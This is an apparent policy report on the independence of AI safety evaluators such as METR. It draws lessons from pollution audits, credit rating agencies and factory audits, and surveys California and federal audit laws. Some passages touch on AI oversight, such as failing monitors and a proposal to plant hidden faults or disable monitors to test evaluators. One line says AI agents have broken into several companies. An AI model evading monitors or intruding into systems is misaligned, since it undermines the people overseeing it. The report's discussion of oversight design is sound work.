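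METR has been open about ties that would be hard to remove with rules. NPR found that it had disclosed close personal relationships between AI company staff and some people on a project, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. METR says its policy balances the skills a project needs against potential bias. That is sensible, but readers can't see how METR applies this policy unless it also reports when it kept someone off a project.

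Published findings are some evidence that these ties have not made METR timid. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In one question, employees estimated the likelihood that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "under 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

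Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants to end such general vetoes, and Anthropic gave up its veto for the embedded team in October.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. The timing makes METR look brave, but METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before,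 which may have pleased investors. The threshold finding is better evidence of independence because it is harder to read as good news for Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR also warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Disclosure cannot remove this leverage over evaluators, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. Readers who know that an evaluator hopes to be invited back can discount a mild report, but they cannot tell by how much.

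Donors' investments are easier to deal with. METR names many of its donors but doesn't disclose their holdings in AI companies. Its ban on donations covers frontier developers' employees, but not large shareholders who have never worked for one. An evaluator could require major donors to declare any stake in a developer, and then publish their answers. Some donors would refuse. METR could probably manage without a few of them, but a new organization with only one prospective donor might not.

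### Embedded staff and capture

Evaluators can lose their independence without any job offer or payment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She meant that inspectors can come to see things as the company does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, almost become their friends, and then find it difficult to criticise the company.

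Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all. He told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents, like one given none, can't get anything done. If he is right on both points, the conversations auditors need also endanger their judgement.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture and are better placed to raise problems. Anthropic has an interest in praising an arrangement it designed, but METR's review of the employee survey supports the point. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold. When METR followed up, it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, which the published text alone would not have revealed.

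METR learned this through correspondence, without being embedded at Anthropic, so the example supports access to people more than it supports embedding. Working alongside staff helps most when an evaluator doesn't yet know what to ask, as when someone mentions over lunch that a monitor keeps failing. It is hard to say how often that happens because embedding is new. Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR's team only in October.

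The episode also shows how cooperation can make a public record less critical. METR dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. Such a correction is good, since the aim is accurate risk reports. But readers who skip the appendix, where METR explains the change, will see a slightly too favorable picture of Anthropic's first draft.

Rotating staff is the usual remedy for capture. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of examiners who rotate. If METR kept six people inside Anthropic, replaced them every six months and let nobody return for two years, it would need 30 people for Anthropic alone, because each person could serve only one half-year in five. In October it had fewer than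 50 employees.

A simpler safeguard would be for colleagues who never visit the developer to check the embedded team's conclusions. Anthropic's confidentiality rules make this difficult because they prevent the team from sharing its findings with the rest of METR. Letting two or three named METR reviewers see the full evidence would add only a small risk of leaks, and would give the public some protection if the team's friendliness with the developer biased its conclusions.

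### Who authorises an evaluator

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would be a private organisation that decided for itself which dangers to look for. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the Forum's launch, describes the members as independent organisations working "in the public interest", but no public body gave them that job. As Reuters reported, experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and private donors decide which evaluators can afford to take part.

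An evaluator needs a stronger mandate the closer it comes to being an oversight body. If it only publishes findings, it needs no more authorisation than a journalist or professor does to criticise a company, and readers can ignore it. But once a finding can delay a release or lead to a company losing its licence, the evaluator is using power over other people.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom has argued that independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers against government standards, could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls this fanciful and points out that the facts about vaccine safety have not protected vaccines from politics.

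Facts and choices are also hard to separate within a single verdict. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. The estimate is technical, but whether to call the risk "low" depends on what people would accept in return for the model's benefits, and an evaluator's expertise gives it no special authority to decide that. METR, a nonprofit, judged whether Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had chosen.

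Abdu and Jacobs argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that using evaluations to govern AI shifts power over policy, in part to the companies that help design them, even though evaluations seem like neutral measurements. Even the choice of what to evaluate has this effect. METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Someone who has lost a job to a biased hiring program, or found fake intimate pictures of herself online, might have chosen to study those harms first.

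The evaluators with the deepest access also have narrow expertise. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR acknowledged in its review of the February risk report that it lacked the expertise to examine closely how Anthropic's argument applied to fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. SecureBio can help with expertise on biological weapons. *PNAS* or a heart association could call on thousands of specialists to fill such gaps, but AI evaluators can turn to only a few organisations.

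People in other professions and countries can notice flaws that AI engineers miss. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues that users, journalists, lawyers and doctors around the world should be able to report flaws in AI systems. A doctor may recognise dangerous advice that looks fine to a programmer, and a Swahili speaker can notice a safeguard that works only in English. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. The evaluators METR and Transluce are based in Berkeley and San Francisco, but people use these models all over the world.

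The evaluators have taken some steps in this direction. Transluce's mental health evaluation deals with a harm that ordinary users face now. The Center for Democracy & Technology belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman treats the Center as an exception to the pattern of shared funding he describes. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, signed the Forum's letter urging developers to let evaluators publish their disagreements, but signing it does not give anyone a say in what METR or Apollo tests next.

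Evaluators could give outsiders more say without waiting for a law. Before a project begins, METR could publish the questions it plans to investigate and invite patients' groups, trade unions and foreign researchers to propose others. It would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them, and it would still make the final choice. But it could list the proposals it turned down, so that critics could challenge its priorities as well as its results.

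## Who pays and who chooses the auditor: experiments and statistical studies

Researchers can test whether a conflict of interest changes what auditors report by changing how companies get their auditors and comparing the audit reports with independent measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

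### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

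The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
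- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne dust, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so the auditors were probably making up passing readings rather than lowering real ones.

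Across all the pollutants, auditors whom the plants had hired falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm, when assigned by the researchers, was less likely to report that a plant met the limit, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the experiment. The researchers also chose the plants at random, so the two groups probably didn't differ much to begin with, and the researchers' checks found them similar.

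About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and the same would be true of an AI developer if nobody could penalise it for what an evaluator found.

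The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can compete for work by being lenient. If someone else chooses the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can offer a bribe. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But the bonus started at all those plants at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

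Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund therefore rely on only part of what worked in Gujarat. The researchers also raised the money for the fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that companies would pay into one. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that certification and rotation will keep AI evaluators honest, because Gujarat already had both when its auditors were making up readings.

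### When a third rating agency grew

If companies can choose lenient auditors, new auditors may just give them more choice. The history of credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, offers a test. The agencies once charged investors for ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging borrowers instead, as cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share the ratings. An AI evaluator that publishes its reports would have the same trouble getting readers to pay.

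Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the differences in Fitch's growth across industries to examine how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as competition increased. The quality of their ratings fell on all three of the paper's measures.

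First, when Fitch's market share rose by one standard deviation, between one in nine and one in five firms received a rating one step higher, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. This matters because many investment rules depend on the grades keeping the same meaning.

Second, ratings became less informative about bond prices. Investors usually demand a higher return on a riskier bond, so accurate ratings should track those returns. The link between ratings and returns was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large market share than in those where it had a small one.

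Third, ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had about 13% of the market, firms with a speculative (low) rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating, compared with 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had about 31%. This comparison relies on fewer than 200 defaults.

Fitch's market share did not vary at random across industries, so something else about those industries could explain the results. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch did not grow faster where firms were borrowing more. Accounting figures also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so it had not just entered industries that were hard to judge. A larger Fitch share still went with higher ratings when they replaced its actual share with a forecast based on its 1995 position. These checks make the finding more believable but don't settle it.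 *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question with its own controls for the way Fitch's growth might reflect conditions in each industry.

Moody's and S&P rated nearly every American corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid, so a company could not easily escape a bad rating by going elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead affected ratings by reducing the future profits that a good reputation would bring, which gave the agencies less reason to protect it. If they are right, stopping developers from choosing their evaluators may not be enough. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees may still become more lenient if it expects rivals to take much of its future business anyway.

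Competition doesn't always make judgements worse. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best, and evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and everyone soon finds out whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share.

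These studies suggest that another AI evaluator is most likely to help when developers neither choose it nor pay it. The insurance case suggests that one can sometimes help even when developers do choose it. But when AI evaluators judge the risk of a rare disaster, they are more like bond raters than stock analysts, because years may pass before anyone knows whether they were right.

### How new rating agencies gained recognition

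Fitch, founded in 1913, had regulators' recognition when it expanded, which newer agencies struggled to get. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, but only ratings from agencies it recognised. Other laws and regulations then adopted the SEC's category of recognised agencies. According to the SEC, its staff decided whether to recognise an agency by looking at whether the main users of ratings across the country already considered it credible and reliable.

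New credit rating agencies needed investors to use them before regulators would recognise them, but investors had little reason to use an agency that regulators ignored. No law defined a recognised agency, and SEC staff could take as long as they liked to decide whether an agency qualified. Shorter (2006), in *Credit Rating Agency Regulatory Reform*, counted five recognised agencies out of about 130 worldwide. In *H.R. 2990*, a bill that did not become law, the House called the SEC's process "an artificial barrier to entry".

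Congress replaced it with a registration system in the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*. Under the Senate bill that became the Act, as Shorter describes it, an agency could apply after three years in business if at least ten large institutional investors supported it in writing. The SEC normally had to decide within 120 days. It could refuse an agency that lacked enough money or competent managers, but it could not regulate how agencies reached their ratings. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*, the supporting investors must have used the agency's ratings for at least three years. Agencies that the SEC had already recognised did not need this support.

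The reform made the process clearer and faster, but a new agency still had to win customers for three years without official recognition. The reform also let agencies keep charging borrowers. By 2008 the SEC recognised ten agencies, twice as many as in 2006, but an SEC commissioner said three of them still had more than 90% of the market.

A similar rule would be even harder on new AI evaluators. A rating agency can build a record without a company's permission by rating the company's bonds from its published accounts. But if a government recognised only AI evaluators with experience testing unreleased models, developers would effectively decide who could apply.

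### Factory auditors

Many Western brands send private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. On average, an audit reported 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits.

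Short and colleagues found that auditors reported about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They compared audits of the same factory, so the gap doesn't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. Their interviewees also said that a factory's record did not determine who paid. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned payment at random or went back to count the real violations.

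The gap is also much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that brands, which had their own reputations to protect, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, even when the factory got the bill. A bank or hospital that relies on an AI model is in a similar position and could commission an audit before buying, if it had enough bargaining power to make the developer give the auditor internal access.

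The number of violations a team reported also varied with its members' backgrounds. Teams reported about 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. All-male teams reported the fewest. More experienced teams reported more, though each extra year added less. Teams also reported more when their members had taken more of the company's own training courses, but a graduate degree made no clear difference.

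The result on returning auditors supports rotating the evaluators who work inside AI developers, but the 4% loss is small. A new team could easily miss more than that while it learns how a developer trains and monitors its models, which may take months. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The training result may be more useful to a new organisation because it suggests that some auditing skill can be taught on the job. Founders would then depend less on the few researchers whom the developers also want to hire. However, finding a flaw in an AI model is much harder to teach than finding a locked fire exit.

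### Trying the same thing with AI evaluators

None of these studies involved AI evaluators. Random assignment would be the simplest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A regulator or an independent fund could draw an evaluator by lot for each major release. This would prevent the problem in the repeat-invitation example, where a harsh report reduces the evaluator's chance of another engagement.

But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. If only three qualified, a developer would still get its favourite a third of the time. Whoever decided which evaluators went into the draw would also have a lot of influence, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby them.

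The small number of developers makes an experiment difficult as well. Suppose there were six, and researchers assigned evaluators to three of them at random while the others chose their own. Even if the three assigned evaluators wrote the three most accurate reports, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six. Each developer has many models and safety claims, so researchers could get more data by randomising assignment for each of these instead. They could then compare how the same evaluator reports when a developer chose it and when it was assigned, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms.

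They would still need a way to tell which report was right. In Gujarat, the legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could measure the dust with the same equipment the auditor had used. AI has no agreed limit for most of the risks evaluators study, so honest evaluators can disagree. If their pay depended on matching a second evaluator, as auditors' pay did in the second year of the Gujarat experiment, they might report whatever they expected the second one to report.

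Some AI results are easier to check than pollution, because a developer can save the exact version of a model and let a second team repeat the test, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. Repeating the test works for a score on a set of questions, though it is expensive for long tests of AI agents. It works badly for an investigation like the three-week one METR and Redwood carried out inside OpenAI, where much of the skill lay in deciding where to look. A second team might need another three weeks and might find different problems, but that wouldn't show that the first team had been careless or biased.

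Planting faults would avoid part of this difficulty. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a neutral body could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, or switch off one of a developer's monitors in a test environment, and then send in evaluators who don't know what it did. If evaluators the developer chose reported fewer of the planted faults than equally skilled evaluators who were assigned, that would be direct evidence of leniency. Developers would have to cooperate, and the test would cover only the kinds of faults that somebody had thought to plant.

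The same method could help new evaluators gain recognition. A regulator could give applicants a model with planted faults and accept those who found enough of them, however new they were. Established evaluators should have to take the test too, to avoid repeating the 2006 reform, which exempted older rating agencies from a requirement that newcomers had to meet.

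## Legal authority: what laws, bills and agreements provide

Passing a test with planted faults would help a new evaluator only if somebody with authority recognised the result. California has begun to create that authority. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or give one access.

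Stronger measures exist only as proposals or promises. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills in Congress, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. California's government published a plan for compulsory oversight in November, and the White House released a voluntary accord with leading developers on 29 September. The table compares these texts and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as of early December 2026.

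| Text and status | Who may oversee | Cost of entry | Who pays | Right of access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California (signed) | Auditors the state designates as expert | An application, then annual reports | The company may, at market rates | None | No penalty; courts may consider the fact of an audit |
| AB 1405, California (signed) | Registered auditors | A fee capped at the state's costs; ten years of records | The company may | None | The auditor suggests remedies to the company |
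| California's November plan (recommendations) | IVOs with a state licence | A licence | The company, with a surcharge | Full access to the people and information needed | A court could make further development depend on proof of compliance |
| EU code of practice (in use; companies choose to sign) | Qualified outside evaluators | Expertise, security and confidentiality | — | Adequate access and time | The developer weighs the result in judging the risk |
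| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Licensed IVOs | A licence | The company | — | The regulator could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | IVOs | — | — | — | The government could refuse to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Closed to private bodies | — | A place inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Anthropic's bill (leaked draft) | Evaluators without a licence | No licence | — | — | The government could block a model by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court |
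| White House accord (voluntary) | Any outside auditor or evaluator | No set requirement | The company | Whatever the contract gives | Company staff respond, under a board committee |

### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether OpenAI follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but probably not testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, because that test measures the model rather than the company's controls. An earlier definition, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, also included assessments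 against an "advanced safety standard", but lawmakers dropped that part. METR, Apollo and SecureBio could therefore do much of their present work without registering.

Registration is easy. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. The rules on conduct are more demanding. An auditor must keep its reports and the evidence behind them for at least ten years. It can't audit systems it helped to build, and it can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

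Staff also may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit. If METR's November study of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the evaluator who received a job offer would probably have had to leave the project before discussing it. Earlier versions of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, auditors can seek work there as soon as the audit is finished, so those who hope for a job still have a reason to be lenient.

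The auditor must also describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This gives a developer some reason to be open, since the report would include any refusal. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### What an IVO gains

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Universities, nonprofits, companies and individuals can apply. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses.

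The law sets no minimum number of years in business, so a new organisation with experienced people could qualify. This makes it easier for newcomers to qualify than under the US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. However, the agency has yet to write the detailed criteria, and it could require experience that only developers can provide.

Keeping the designation may be harder than getting it. The agency has to set procedures for suspending an IVO, and these must take account of poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. METR's stolen access key and exposed database could have counted against it in such a review.

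An IVO may charge the company it assesses, as long as no payment depends on the result. The company still chooses which IVO to hire, as polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. It can also hire none, because the law expressly leaves audits voluntary.

Developers' main incentive to be audited is that it may help them in court. One earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the law that passed, the fact that an audit took place is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear.

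This change makes lenient audits less dangerous, since a developer can no longer buy strong legal protection from a friendly certifier. It also makes IVOs' services less valuable to developers. A nonprofit with steady donors can operate despite weaker demand, but a start-up that relies on fees could win state approval and still find no clients.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and open the register by 1 December 2027, more than a year early. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

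### California's plan for compulsory audits

Newsom's order also asked the agency to study tougher rules, including requiring every large developer to embed IVOs in its laboratories. The resulting plan appeared on 18 November. Under its main proposals, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent bodies would test the companies' models throughout training, development and use.

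Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that evaluators would get full access to the people and information they needed, and that the state would see their findings without redactions. A company would have to prove that it complied with the rules. If it couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of any further model development. An IVO backed by those powers would come close to being an oversight body, even though a court would impose the penalty.

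The state would license these IVOs and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the plan, the state would also consider assigning evaluations itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure. It would also help newcomers who know nobody at a developer, if officials were willing to trust them with a frontier model.

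One proposal would put a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public cloud. This would tax a service the state wants companies to buy. It could also favour evaluators that take no fees. A developer would owe no surcharge for using METR, but at a hypothetical rate of 10% it would owe $500,000 for using a start-up that charges $5 million.

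Compulsory audits would quickly run into a shortage of staff. If California required a team of ten at each of six large developers all year round, it would need 60 people, more than METR's entire staff in October. Wiblin, who supports the plan, accepts that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Passing a law would not create experienced evaluators, but the state could license weaker teams, phase in the requirement, or let established evaluators train new ones.

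The plan also needs approval from the legislature, which returns on 7 December. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin sees two quicker routes. One is an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses. The other is a special session, with the law taking effect about three months after it ends. He expects companies to challenge the plan in court, perhaps by arguing that it violates free speech or that California is regulating beyond its borders. An evaluator founded now in anticipation of this plan may therefore need other income for a year or more before any developer has to give it access.

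### The bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give private evaluators the most weight, because it would require government approval before any advanced model could be sold and relies on IVOs for the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs, but Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

That omission matters because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Gadinis (2026) raises the same problem about California's new register in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, arguing that the state will have inspectors but no written standard for them to apply. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds, calling it "premature" and warning that a register without clear standards would breed distrust.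 The Chamber speaks for businesses that would rather avoid the rule, but it is right that two registered auditors could examine the same company and mean different things by "adequate". Without a public standard, an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as METR when it judged whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had chosen.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

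For outside actors, this is the least promising of the three. Nonprofits and start-ups would have no official role in the testing, and the government would try to hire the same scarce people. Some of those people might welcome the move, since a government inspector has a legal right of entry that METR can't give its staff. But the government would start with very little. Its existing testing centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

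Anthropic's bill would make entry easiest. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that evaluators would need no licence (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A newcomer would save the cost of applying but would have no official credential to show a developer that asked why it should trust them. A bad finding would also have little effect, because the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Broken monitoring, for example, would be a serious fault but would not prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

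None of these bills is close to becoming law. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them. If the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it would take another 18 months to come into effect.

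A federal licence could also expose evaluators to political pressure. Gadinis points out that the President has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. An official whom the President can dismiss might hesitate to license an evaluator that had embarrassed the White House. State licences avoid that problem, though governors have political interests too.

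### Europe's qualified duty

Among the texts already in use, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to giving evaluators a right of access. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

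The two main exceptions let a developer skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the duty to get outside testing. It also gives new organisations influence, because each one that qualifies makes it harder for a developer to claim that it could find nobody suitable.

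The evaluator gains access because the developer has a duty to Europe's regulator, and has no right of its own to demand it. A developer with several qualified applicants can still choose the one it prefers.

### The deadline of 31 December

The White House accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders check whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers it a giant loophole that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the checking, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accreditation, but Accenture's business with Anthropic shows that her worry is realistic.

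In the first week of December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had required frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That deadline was less than four weeks away and about three months after the accord.

OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a short time. More than nine weeks passed between Altman's promise and the company's agreements with four evaluators, even though all four already existed and OpenAI had strong public reasons to hurry. A developer starting from nothing in December would have less than half that time to choose an auditor, check its security and settle what the auditor could see and publish.

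The deadline therefore favours organisations that developers already know. Anthropic and OpenAI can cite agreements they have signed. Other developers can turn to large audit and consulting firms, which have standard contracts, insurance and staff they can move from other clients. Desai mentions a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI certification company. It combines a conventional check of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents, and developers can easily buy products like it at short notice.

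The accord sets no qualifications, so a new company is formally as eligible as METR. Established evaluators are also short of staff, so some work could go to newcomers. But a developer under time pressure is more likely to send that work to a firm with thousands of staff than to a start-up it would first have to vet. New evaluators might do better as subcontractors, supplying a biologist or a specialist in AI agents to an audit firm that lacks one.

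Whoever is hired in December will have several months of frontier experience when California publishes its criteria for IVOs in May. If those criteria favour experience, organisations hired under a rushed voluntary promise will have an advantage in getting the official licences. Newcomers would have a better chance if the deadline were later, or if developers could start with a short contract and reopen the choice after six months. The drawback is delay in a year when AI agents have already broken into several companies.

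### The theory of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of regulatory markets, which underlies many IVO proposals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay on the Institute for Law and AI's website, explains how these markets work. The government decides which safety outcomes it wants, licenses private bodies to achieve them, and requires developers to buy oversight from one of those bodies. The private bodies choose their own methods and compete for clients, while the government holds them accountable for the results.

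Suppose the government wants AI agents to use the internet only when a company has authorised it. One IVO might charge $20 million a year to have people read the agents' logs, while another charges $10 million to have software read them. If both catch every violation, developers will hire the cheaper one and safety will cost less. A regulator writing detailed rules might have required people to read the logs, and kept that rule long after better software existed.

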